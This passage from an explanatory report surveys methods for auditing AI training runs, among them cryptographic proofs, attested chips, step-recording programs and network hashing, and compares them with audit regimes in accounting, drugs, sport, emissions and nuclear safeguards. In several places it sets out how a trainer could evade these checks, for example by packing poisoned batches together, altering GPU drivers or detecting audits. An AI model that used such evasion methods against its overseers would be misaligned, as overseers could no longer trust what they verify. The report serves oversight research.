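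Little of the design has been built yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s and found that deterministic training was slower by 1.6% with inputs of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192. A first version of the hashing added 1.6–3.3% overhead, which they assume better software will reduce to 0.5–1.5%. The proving times, the $326,000 budget and the total for a 405-billion-weight model are all calculated rather than measured.

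Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, even for a model with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one their riskiest milestone and say failure would force them to redesign the protocol. It is one of 13 open problems they list, so the claim "is possible" in their title is still a prediction.

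The 2–10% figure excludes the overhead of making tensor parallelism deterministic. In their tests, the settings that did this cut bandwidth between GPUs in a server by 64–89%, although a custom kernel might avoid most of the loss. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that send tokens to separate experts, such as DeepSeek-V4.

The estimate also assumes that a chip adds products one at a time and rounds after each addition. Badash and colleagues found that an H100's Tensor Cores add 17 numbers at once, so an honest trainer using H100s could fail a proof built on the simpler rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that each type of chip needs its own version of the check, and they leave a general method for producing these versions to future work.

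### Chips that sign a statement

Attested hardware avoids most of the extra computation that proofs require, because the chip runs the program normally and then signs a statement about what it ran. Typically, a protected part of the chip hashes the program before running it, then signs a statement containing that hash with a secret key that the chip's maker vouches for. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a training program it has inspected. If the program also hashes the dataset and the final weights and adds these hashes to the statement, the auditor can link the model to its data without seeing either.

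Trusted hardware can protect both the trainer and the data's owners. In an example from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, several hospitals want to train one diagnostic model on all their patients' records. Each hospital sends its records in encrypted form to a protected environment, and only the finished model leaves it. In a related example, patients contribute their own records, and their software checks the environment's signed statement before sending anything.

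A signed statement from trusted hardware shows which program ran, but the auditor still has to check that the program is correct. The statement also can't show that the data was genuine before it reached the chip.

The slowdown from protected hardware is uncertain for a large training run. Akgül and colleagues report that it added 3–6% to the running time, but they protected only the software that chose the data and enforced the settings. The activations and gradients stayed outside the protected environment, so the figure does not measure the slowdown from protecting the training itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns of high overheads for work that moves a lot of data in and out of the protected environment, as training on thousands of chips does.

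The auditor has to trust whoever controls the signing keys. A chip maker could approve a key for a chip that signs false statements, or a government could compel it to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for international agreements, since only a few companies make such chips. A country is unlikely to accept a rival's claim about a training run just because a company in the rival's territory has signed it.

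Trusted hardware is also hard to secure physically, because the trainer usually owns the chips and can have private access to them for years. If the trainer extracted the signing key from one chip, it could sign statements about training that never happened. Protected environments have also repeatedly leaked secrets through side channels, such as the time an operation takes. An auditor would therefore want seals, cameras or inspections as well as signatures, at least when the trainer has a lot to gain from cheating.

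### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's method, published in 2026, needs no special chips. A program on the trainer's computer watches the run, records every step and occasionally repeats one. For each step, the program does the following:

1. It records a short sketch of the weights and hashes of the optimizer state and the batch.
2. The trainer performs the step, and the program records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
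3. A pseudo-random number, which depends on everything recorded so far, decides whether to check the step. In the main tests, this happened about 1% of the time.
4. If the step comes up, the program repeats it on the trainer's chips. It compares the sketch and the full optimizer state with the recorded ones, and writes one of the weights into the record.
5. It signs the record, adds a hash of the previous record, and replaces its signing key.

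The last step links the records in a chain, so changing one would break the links after it. Each new signing key comes from the previous one through a one-way function, so someone who stole the current key could not use it to re-sign earlier records.

The repeat happens immediately, on the same chips and with the same compiled program. This avoids drift between machines, and the trainer doesn't have to save a checkpoint for every step. The trainer must still remove true nondeterminism first, so that the step gives the same bits both times.

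#### How the sketch works

Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, as the Open-1B run showed. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix by a narrow, fixed matrix and hash the much smaller result. Suppose a row contains two weights, 5 and 10, and the fixed matrix has a single column containing 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch of the row is

5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11

If the trainer secretly changes the first weight to 5.4, the sketch becomes 11.24. To hide this, the trainer must also change the second weight to 9.7. With more columns, the trainer has to change more weights. If a row contains 4,096 weights and its sketch contains 41 numbers, any hidden change must alter at least 42 weights in that row. A random check of individual weights is then more likely to find the change.

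The protection is limited because the trainer could confine the change to one row of one matrix, and 42 altered weights among two billion would be very hard to find by sampling. Liu and Sharma tested a more ambitious attack on a model with 100 million weights. They tried to change its output on chosen text while keeping its sketch and its other output the same, but the sketch exposed every altered model they report.

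#### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma trained language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights, using two GPUs for the largest. Training took at most 19% longer than usual and needed at most 11% more GPU memory. Repeating about 1% of the steps adds only about 1% to training time, so most of the slowdown presumably comes from copying, sketching and hashing. The auditor can check the finished record on a single processor core, without storing all of it at once.

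The method caught nearly all changes to the training data at the rates that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. However, Liu and Sharma spread these changes evenly over the run. A trainer who packed all its poisoned examples into a few batches would probably escape detection, as with other spot checks. Checking 1% of steps gives a 95% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 299 steps, but only about a 10% chance if ten are false. Checking 10% of steps would raise the chance of catching ten false ones to 65%, but would require repeating about a tenth of the run.

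The trainer must also be unable to start again whenever a check goes badly. Liu and Sharma's proof therefore assumes that each run gets one attempt and that the verifier rejects any run the trainer abandons. A large run would need a less strict rule, since hardware faults often interrupt such runs.

#### What the auditor learns

The trainer doesn't have to show the auditor its code or intermediate checkpoints, but the auditor needs the starting state and the final weights to confirm that the record belongs to the model. This is no obstacle if the weights are public, but a company that keeps its weights secret would still have to trust the auditor with them.

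The record also contains a fingerprint of every stretch of L consecutive tokens in the training data. To check whether a particular text was in that data, someone can compute the text's fingerprints and look for them in the record. The search finds only exact copies, so changing one token in every stretch would defeat it. Liu and Sharma claim that if the trainer releases only the weights, the method can expose undeclared data but not a false claim that something was left out.

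These fingerprints may reveal more than Liu and Sharma intend. Each one is a sum of the tokens multiplied by powers of a fixed number a, reduced modulo a large prime p. Neighbouring stretches differ by one token at each end, so

next fingerprint − a × this fingerprint = new token − aᴸ × old token (modulo p)

Anyone comparing texts with the record has to know a and p. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens gives 10 billion possible pairs of old and new tokens. If p is much larger than that, usually only one pair will fit, and a reader could recover most of the text from long sequences. A trainer with confidential data should therefore put each fingerprint through an ordinary hash function before publishing it. Matching would still work, but recovering the text would require guessing whole stretches of it.

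#### Can the trainer alter the program?

The method works only if the trainer cannot tamper with the program that makes the record. Liu and Sharma offer two ways to protect that program. Their formal proof covers the version that runs it inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The other version is faster and more practical, but its guarantee is weaker. It scrambles the program's code to hide its keys and logic, and assumes that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate the program.

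Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls its training script, data, memory and storage. A company that owns a data centre also controls the operating system, the GPU drivers and the machines. It could study the program for months, or change a driver so that the chips return stored results when the program tries to repeat a step.

The assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models that Liu and Sharma have set up. It is much weaker for a company that would lose a valuable model if a regulator found that the company had broken a rule. Running the program on attested hardware would make tampering harder, but the auditor would then have to trust the chip maker too.

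### Records made outside the trainer's control

All the methods above start from a run that the trainer has declared. Shavit's 2023 design also tries to find undeclared runs. Each AI chip's firmware would occasionally log a hash of the part of a model's weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later read the logs of a random sample of chips, and the trainer would have to match each logged hash to a training transcript. A hash that matched no transcript would suggest a hidden run.

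If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips, inspecting 299 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part. This assumes that every chip in the run logged a hash of the weights at least once during it. An honest trainer must also be able to produce the exact weights behind every logged hash, either by saving them at the time or by recreating them bit for bit, because even a one-bit difference changes the hash.

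The inspectors would see only hashes at first. Somebody would still have to replay part of a transcript to confirm that it leads to the logged weights, and this would happen on the neutral cluster mentioned earlier. The cluster would take in the data and weights and output only the result. Both sides would have to be sure that it kept no copies and reported the result accurately.

Hashing, commitments and training transcripts exist now, but this design also needs logging firmware and a neutral cluster, which would have to be built. Companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and Shavit notes that many of these chips lacked the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to upgrade them or even find them. A training run small enough to fit on such chips would escape the system.

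In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' June 2026 proposal, an auditor would attach a passive device to the cables between the trainer's servers to hash the traffic without storing it. Without this outside record, a trainer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. If the trainer later reran a step exactly, its traffic should produce the same hashes. The auditor could also count the exchanges to determine how many steps the servers had performed, and so detect whether the trainer had trained for longer than it declared.

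Devices that copy network traffic are already on sale, but the proposal needs an open design that can hash at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, can hash about 10 gigabytes a second. Cards like this could be a temporary solution, although the auditor would have to trust the card's maker and firmware.

Engineers also need a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model, because NVIDIA's communication library does not guarantee a fixed format. The devices cannot monitor traffic between GPUs inside one server, so they would miss much of the work in a run that uses tensor parallelism.

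Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept for their whole system would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years to develop and deploy special verification chips. This comparison favours their design, because the 36 months leaves out the considerable work of turning a proof of concept into a system installed in every large data centre.

### What each method reveals and requires

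The costs below come from different experiments and estimates, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | What the auditor sees | Whom or what one must trust | Largest model shown | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | A proof and hashes | The cryptography and the proving software | 13 billion weights, one LoRA step | About 250 seconds per step |
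| Akgül and colleagues' fine-tuning system | A proof, hashes and the rules for the data | The same, plus the labels on the data | Not stated | 17–31 seconds per step |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design for frontier training | Proofs of sampled work, hashes, and the model's approximate size | The same as VeriLoRA, plus the network devices | None | Projected at 2–10% for the trainer |
| Attested hardware | A signed statement | The chip maker, the chip's physical security and the training program | None; the test covered only supporting software | 3–6% in that test |
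| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | The starting state, final weights and fingerprints of the data | The recording program and its publisher | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory |
| Shavit's chip logs and neutral cluster | Hashes; the cluster receives the data and weights | The chip maker, the register of chips and the cluster's operator | None | Not measured |
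| Hashes of network traffic | Hashes and the number of exchanges | Whoever builds and installs the devices | None | Projected at almost nothing for the trainer, plus the price of the devices |

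## How do auditors in other regulated industries check work they cannot fully repeat?

Auditors in other regulated industries usually repeat only a sample of the work they check. They also test material that the company had to keep and compare the company's records with records from other people. The rules in these industries also settle practical questions that most proposals for auditing training runs leave open, such as who pays the auditor and what happens when a file is missing.

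Five regimes make useful comparisons:

- Company accounts: accounting firms audit US listed companies under standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).
- Drugs: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the laboratories that test new drugs for safety and the factories that make them.
- Sport: laboratories with accreditation from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) test athletes' urine and blood.
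- Vehicle emissions: regulators, or test services that they approve, measure exhaust gases before a new model goes on sale.
- Nuclear safeguards: inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

### How much of the work do inspectors repeat?

Accounting has the closest counterpart to replay. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, calls it reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure or control that the company's staff originally performed. For example, if staff must match every invoice to a delivery note before paying it, the auditor might take 60 paid invoices and match them again.

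Reperformance is one of seven procedures in the standard, and some of the others could also help audit training runs. In a confirmation, the auditor writes directly to an outside party, such as a bank. For a training run, the auditor could ask the cloud provider how many chip-hours it billed. In an analytical procedure, the auditor compares figures that should correlate, such as declared computing and electricity use. That comparison would be crude, because a run the size of Grok-3's would use only about 5% of a year's capacity at the largest known data centre. The auditor may also question the company's staff, but under the standard, their answers alone are not sufficient evidence.

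Financial auditors can test every item, pick particular items, or draw a sample. If they pick items because they look suspicious or cover large sums, the PCAOB does not let them project the results to the rest. The same limit applies to an auditor of a training run who replays the last segment and the segments where the weights moved most. Finding nothing wrong in those segments is little evidence about the others, so the auditor also needs to replay a random sample.

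Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, auditors should individually examine any item that could, by itself, contain more error than they can tolerate. In a company's accounts, this usually means only a few very large transactions, but in a training run, a trainer might be able to plant a backdoor in any segment. An auditor who applied this rule to the claim "this model has no backdoor" would therefore have to replay the whole run. Sampling works much better for a claim about the total amount of computing, because a single false segment hardly changes the total.

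Auditors also cannot find what a company left out of its records by sampling those records. The PCAOB suggests looking for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents, since goods that left the warehouse should appear there even if the sale is missing from the accounts. To look for unrecorded purchases, the auditor can start from later payments. To find undeclared training runs, an auditor needs a similar outside source, such as chip logs, network traffic or a cloud provider's invoices.

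The other regimes repeat less of the original work. A safety study on animals can take two years, and FDA inspectors do not run it again. Federal drug rules (21 CFR Part 58) require the laboratory to keep the raw data needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study's report. An inspector can trace a figure in the report back to the worksheet where a technician first recorded it. This resembles checking a training transcript for gaps and contradictions without running any of it.

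Drug factories keep some of the material they use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a factory must keep a reserve sample from each lot of an active ingredient in every shipment. The sample must be at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests, except those for sterility and fever-causing contamination. A similar rule covers the finished drug. An inspector can therefore retest the material without remaking the batch. The factory must also justify how many containers it samples on arrival. The criteria in CustomsMobile's copy of the rule include the variability of the material, the desired confidence and precision, and the supplier's past quality.

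In anti-doping, the athlete's urine goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a prohibited substance in bottle A, the athlete can ask it to open and analyse bottle B, and can attend or send a representative. If the B result does not confirm the A result, the positive finding is dismissed. The second test guards against mistakes in the analysis, but it cannot correct a mistake made before the bottles were sealed, because both bottles come from the same collection.

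The reliability of sealed samples also depends on the people who store them. Richard McLaren's 2016 investigation for WADA found that, during the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials secretly opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replaced the urine with clean samples. A published hash is a stronger safeguard for training records because a record altered later would not match it.

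### The Volkswagen case

The PCAOB warns auditors that people may perform a procedure differently when someone is watching. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. In a standard test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in September 2015 that Volkswagen's software detected these conditions from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

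Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud, because the cars would have passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. It admitted that its software cheated the test only after regulators tested repaired cars and refused to approve its next diesel models.

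The European Union has since required on-road tests as well as laboratory tests. Traffic, weather and portable instruments make the on-road results less precise, so regulators allowed a margin. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, new models could at first emit 2.1 times that limit, or 168 milligrams, and later 1.43 times, or about 114 milligrams.

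A trainer can cheat in the same way only if it knows a check is under way. An ordinary replay audit is fairly safe, because the trainer has already committed to its checkpoints. Checks that run on the trainer's own machines, such as Liu and Sharma's repeated steps or a supervised replay, are more vulnerable to this kind of cheating. The on-road tests worked because the researchers measured cars in ordinary use with their own instruments. The closest equivalent in a data centre would be devices that continuously hash the traffic between a trainer's servers, provided the trainer does not control them.

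People who test a finished model for backdoors face the same problem. They can try a wider range of inputs, as the on-road tests covered a wider range of driving conditions, but they cannot try every input.

### Who keeps the evidence, and for how long?

In accounting, the auditor keeps a file on the audit, separate from the company's own books. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires accounting firms to keep this file for at least seven years, according to a background note to the PCAOB's *AS 1215*. The version of *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 requires the auditor to complete the file within 14 days of releasing the audit report. After that, the auditor may not delete documents but may add them, recording a date, a name and a reason for each addition.

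The file must also let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. In a similar test of a training transcript, an engineer who has never worked for the trainer could try, early in the run, to replay one segment from the transcript alone. If the engineer had to ask the trainer which library version to install, the transcript would be incomplete.

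Accounting auditors can often record how to find a document again instead of keeping a copy. The PCAOB gives the example of recording that a sample started with invoice 452 and included every 40th invoice after it. A replay auditor could record the random number used to select the segments, the hashes of the checkpoints, the software versions and the results. This record would take almost no storage and reveal little about the model.

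However, a second auditor could repeat the replay only if the trainer still had the checkpoints. In the earlier trillion-weight example, the trainer would have to keep 14 petabytes for seven years, even in the 1,000-segment version. An auditor who instead copied both checkpoints of all 258 selected segments would hold up to 7.2 petabytes of the trainer's most valuable secrets.

Drug rules tie the retention period to the product. The factory must keep a batch's records for at least one year after the batch expires, according to the eCFR's *General requirements*. It must generally keep a reserve sample of an active ingredient until one year after the last lot of medicine containing it expires. For safety studies, Part 58 generally sets a retention period of two years after the FDA approves the drug or five years after the company submits the results, whichever is shorter.

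A model has no expiry date, so the retention period for its training records would have to start from some other date. The trainer could keep the records until a year after withdrawing the model from use. That would not work for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can go on using a copy. A fixed period from the last release, as in accounting, would be easier to enforce.

Anti-doping laboratories can store samples for up to ten years and analyse them again with better methods. New tests on samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics exposed more than 100 athletes whose original results had been clean. Keeping checkpoints could help auditors in the same way. An auditor in 2030 might replay a segment from 2026 with an emulator that costs less to run, or look for a type of backdoor that nobody knew about at the time. The auditor can also replay a checkpoint any number of times, because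 replaying doesn't use it up the way analysis uses up urine.

### How much difference do inspectors accept?

Accountants decide in advance how much error they can accept in an account without the financial statements becoming misleading. They call this the tolerable misstatement. In an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, so 50 in all, and finds that the company has overstated them by $3,000. Because the sample is a twentieth of the population, the projected error is

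$3,000 ÷ (50/1,000) = $60,000

The auditor compares this projection with the tolerable misstatement and allows for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. In another example, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. A projected error of $10,000 gives the auditor reasonable assurance, but one close to $50,000 does not.

This works because errors in money add up, and an extra $100 counts the same wherever it appears in the account. In training, the effect of an error depends on where it occurs and who chose it. In *OVIG*'s tests, interfering with 1% of the steps was enough to change each targeted answer. A regulator therefore can't justify allowing 5% of a run to be false on the grounds that accountants sometimes accept an error of 5%.

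The same standard mentions 5% in a different context, as a possible tolerable rate of failure for a company's internal controls when the auditor wants to rely heavily on them. By the formula for spot checks given earlier, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of noticing such a rate needs to test

ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 59

items. A failed control does not necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong. An unsigned payment may still have been a proper one. In a training audit, a 5% tolerance might suit record-keeping, such as how often the trainer forgot to log a hash, but it would be far too loose for the training steps themselves.

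Accounting auditors also consider why an error occurred. According to the PCAOB, an auditor who finds fraud should ordinarily take a broader look at the audit than one who finds a mistake. Most of the tolerance schemes described earlier measure only the size of a difference, so they cannot show whether anyone intended it.

The standard focuses less on the risk of wrongly finding an error than on the risk of missing one. It treats a wrong finding mainly as a loss of efficiency, because further checks would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. The same reasoning applies to a failed tolerance check only if a more reliable check is available. If the trainer did not use deterministic software, there may be no such check, and an honest trainer would remain under suspicion.

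Anti-doping rules allow for measurement error in the athlete's favour. For substances that athletes may use up to a threshold, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets a higher decision limit, and laboratories report a finding only above that limit. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine and the decision limit is 1,200. WADA sets the gap so that a sample exactly at the threshold would exceed the decision limit through measurement error no more than about 5% of the time.

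To set such a limit, WADA has to know how accurately its laboratories measure. It regularly tests them with samples whose contents it knows but does not disclose. A regulator could test replay auditors the same way, by giving them an unlabeled mix of honest and falsified runs. The results would show how often each auditor rejected an honest run, a rate that researchers have so far measured mainly on their own equipment.

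Nuclear inspectors face a problem much like numerical drift. The IAEA assumes that a state might be able to make one bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measurements of the total are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Tightening the tolerance would produce false accusations, but leaving it at 80 kilograms could let a diversion go unnoticed.

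The IAEA therefore combines measurement with other checks. Inspectors seal containers, install cameras, and send samples to several laboratories in different countries so that no single laboratory decides the result. In a training audit, a trusted record of what the machines did could likewise make up for a tolerance that is too wide to rule out cheating.

### Who chooses the inspector, and who pays?

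A US listed company pays its own auditor, but a committee of its board, rather than its managers, is supposed to choose the firm. The eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* makes this committee responsible for appointing the auditor, setting its fee, overseeing its work and settling its disagreements with management. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it, apart from their board seats. The company must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate for the audit.

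The auditor must be independent too. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would consider the auditor capable of impartial judgment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looks first at whether the relationship

- gives the auditor an interest in common or in conflict with the client
- puts the auditor in the position of checking its own work
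- makes the auditor act as the client's management or employee
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client

The rule also bars an accounting firm from owning shares in a company it audits. Someone who worked on an audit generally has to wait about a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client.

The rival laboratories and cloud providers with enough chips to audit a very large training run would struggle to meet these conditions, and a provider that owned shares in the trainer could not meet them. A company that wrote the trainer's replay library or recording program would be checking its own work.

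The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, an index to its guidance, lists contingent fees among the subjects that its independence rules cover. These are fees that depend on a result, and the rules bar them for auditors. Some schemes for auditing training instead pay auditors for every planted deviation they find. This bounty gives a lazy auditor a reason to work hard, which a fixed fee does not, but it might also tempt an auditor to report something that isn't there. Planting the deviations reduces some of this temptation because whoever planted them knows the right answer.

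In the other regimes, the inspected party has less influence over who inspects it. The FDA sends its own inspectors, although the laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit whose staff are independent of the study. The sports body that orders a doping test chooses an accredited laboratory and pays for the analysis. The IAEA also sends its own inspectors and its member states fund it, but a state can object to a particular inspector.

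European car makers, by contrast, could choose which approved test service to pay, and in which country. After the Volkswagen case, the EU gave the European Commission power to test cars already on the market and to fine manufacturers. A training audit in which the trainer can reject any auditor would be closer to the old European system than to any of the others.

### What happens when records are missing?

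An accounting auditor who cannot examine something can withhold full approval without accusing the client. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the possible effects of a stated gap, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. The auditor should ordinarily disclaim if the client has imposed restrictions that significantly limit the audit. Either response is also appropriate when evidence about an uncertain item once existed but the client's record-retention policy has made it unavailable.

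These options would be useful in training audits. Under the deadline rule of Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer whose disk breaks fails the audit just as one who cheats does. An auditor could instead report that the run replayed correctly except for the possible effects of steps 400 to 500, whose data the trainer had erased. The client or regulator could decide whether that was good enough. If the trainer refused to hand over half the checkpoints, the auditor would give no opinion.

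The PCAOB also has a rule for items missing from a sample. The auditor first assumes that all of them are wrong, and needs to look for other evidence only if that would change the conclusion. In either case, the auditor asks why the items are missing and whether the reason casts doubt on management's honesty.

Suppose a regulator treats four failures in a sample of 100 segments as misconduct, and the auditor cannot replay two of the segments. If the other 98 pass, the trainer passes even if the missing two are counted as failures. If two of the 98 fail, counting the missing two as failures brings the total to four, so the auditor has to find another way to check the missing segments.

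Auditors must also answer for gaps in their own files. If a file does not show that the auditor performed a check, the PCAOB requires persuasive other evidence that it was done, and a spoken explanation alone is not enough. The California Business and Professions Code goes further and presumes that work missing from the required documentation was not done, unless the auditor proves otherwise. A similar rule for training runs would make it harder for an auditor to copy the trainer's hashes and claim to have replayed a segment.

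US law treats a drug as adulterated if the factory did not follow the manufacturing rules, including those on records, even if nothing is physically wrong with the drug. The FDA will not consider a safety study in support of an application if the laboratory that ran it refuses an inspection. Anti-doping rules treat refusing a test as a violation in itself.

Nuclear inspectors cannot force their way into a site, so they can only report a refusal. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused access to two sites where inspectors expected to find more evidence, and in 1993 the IAEA's board reported the matter to the United Nations Security Council. Inspectors could tell from the samples that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium it left out.

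| Regime | Does the inspector redo the work? | Who keeps the evidence, and for how long? | What difference is acceptable? | Who chooses and pays? | What if evidence is missing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company accounts | A sample of it | The auditor keeps the audit file for seven years | An amount of money that the auditor sets for each account | Independent directors choose; the company pays | Other evidence, a qualified opinion or no opinion |
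| Drugs | No, but inspectors can trace the data and retest reserve samples | The laboratory or factory, for a period tied to approval or expiry | The drug's specification | The government | The FDA can reject the study or treat the drug as adulterated |
| Anti-doping | The analysis, on a second sealed sample | The laboratory, for up to ten years | A margin for measurement error above some thresholds | The sports body that orders the test | Refusing a test is a violation |
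| Vehicle emissions (EU) | The test, in a laboratory and on the road | Mainly the manufacturer | A fixed multiple of the laboratory limit on the road | The manufacturer, with checks by public authorities since the reforms | Regulators can refuse approval |
| Nuclear safeguards | Counts and measurements, often on a sample | The state or plant, for at least five years | Measurement error, judged against the amount needed for a bomb | The IAEA; its member states pay | A report to the IAEA's board and possibly the Security Council |

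### Does the comparison hold for training runs?

Reserve samples and checkpoints both let an auditor test later what the company had earlier. A reserve sample is part of the finished material, so an auditor who tests it learns little about how the factory made it. The same is true of a copy of the final weights. With a checkpoint, the auditor can restart the trainer's process and see whether it reaches the next checkpoint.

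The strongest objection to borrowing from these regimes is that a training run can, in principle, be repeated exactly. A chemist cannot recreate an old batch exactly, and no two drives have the same traffic and weather, so inspectors in those fields must accept a margin of error. If a trainer uses deterministic software and keeps a full transcript, an auditor with the right equipment needs no such margin. On this view, adopting rules on tolerable error would weaken training audits unnecessarily.

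Open-source software offers a precedent for such exactness. Hatta describes reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Projects such as Debian, a widely used free operating system, adopted them so that users could detect whether a build server had altered a program. Hatta argues that AI developers should do the same, and calls full reproducibility of current deep learning "difficult but not impossible".

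The objection is right that the arithmetic can be repeated exactly, which is a good reason to demand exact replay where the trainer can provide it. But building a program usually takes minutes or hours, so many volunteers can check the same one, whereas few organizations could repeat a very large training run. An auditor who can repeat any step exactly, but has the computing power to repeat only a few, still has to sample. Exact replay also does not reveal undeclared runs or replace missing data. The accounting rules on sampling, omitted items and incomplete records therefore apply even to a run that repeats bit for bit.

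The established regimes also have agreed standards, which training audits mostly lack. Accountants compare a company's books with published accounting principles, and a laboratory compares a drug with its specification. No comparable standard defines a complete training transcript. Hatta discusses two attempts to define openness in AI. The Open Source Initiative's definition asks for enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, which is too little for a replay. The highest tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework asks for the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. According to Hatta, even releasing everything in that tier would not guarantee that someone else would get identical weights.

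Calibration is another weakness. A regulator can check a portable emissions meter against a gas of known composition, but the tolerances for training described earlier varied widely between models, and most came from the people who designed the audit. Even with exact replay, someone would have to show that the replay software was correct.

Nuclear inspection has been compared with AI in the most detail. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. They find that agreements to share knowledge or resources are about as verifiable as earlier agreements on similarly sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy. They rate rules about what a data centre may compute as much harder to check and unverifiable today, but expect that about five years of serious effort could change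 this.

Computation is harder to inspect from outside because satellites and spies reveal little about what a chip is calculating. The inspected state has to cooperate, but the access needed to prove its compliance might also expose its secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest using a data centre that both sides have verified and special verification hardware, much as Shavit proposes a neutral cluster and logging on chips. They also point out that near the end of the Cold War, better methods of verifying missiles made new arms agreements possible, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. If the same happened with AI, research on replay and proofs would affect which rules governments were willing to adopt, as well as how they enforced them.

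Even with shared methods, auditors would still need access. The FDA can turn down a drug, a stock exchange must refuse to list a company that breaks the rules on audit committees, and a sports body can ban an athlete who avoids a test. Drug makers and companies open their records, and athletes give samples, because they would otherwise lose something they need. Most proposals for auditing training runs assume that the trainer will hand over its transcript, but it may have little reason to do so without a similar consequence.

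## What access do current AI laws and voluntary commitments give an auditor?

None of the AI laws in Illinois, California, New York or the European Union appears to require a trainer to keep the records needed for a replay, and none appears to expressly let an auditor rerun any training. Illinois and the EU come closest, because an auditor or regulator there can ask for whatever material a particular check needs, but this helps only if the trainer still has it.

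In the table, "not required" means that the text is silent or imposes no duty.

| Law or commitment | Outside audit | Checkpoints and data order | Code | Hardware details | Logs | Rerunning training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
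| California AB 1405 | Regulates auditors only | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Apparently not required | Apparently not required | Apparently not required | Apparently not required | Apparently not required |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No regular audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Not required | The Commission can request source code | Amount of computing and training time, on request | Not required | Not required |
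| White House accord | External auditor, voluntary | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Embedded evaluators, voluntary | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company |

### Illinois: an audit of the trainer's promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The rule applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only AI law in the United States with such an audit requirement.

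The auditor checks whether the trainer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. A safety framework is the trainer's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The trainer has to follow the framework it writes, so the audit mostly checks whether it kept its own promises, which may have little to do with how it trained the model.

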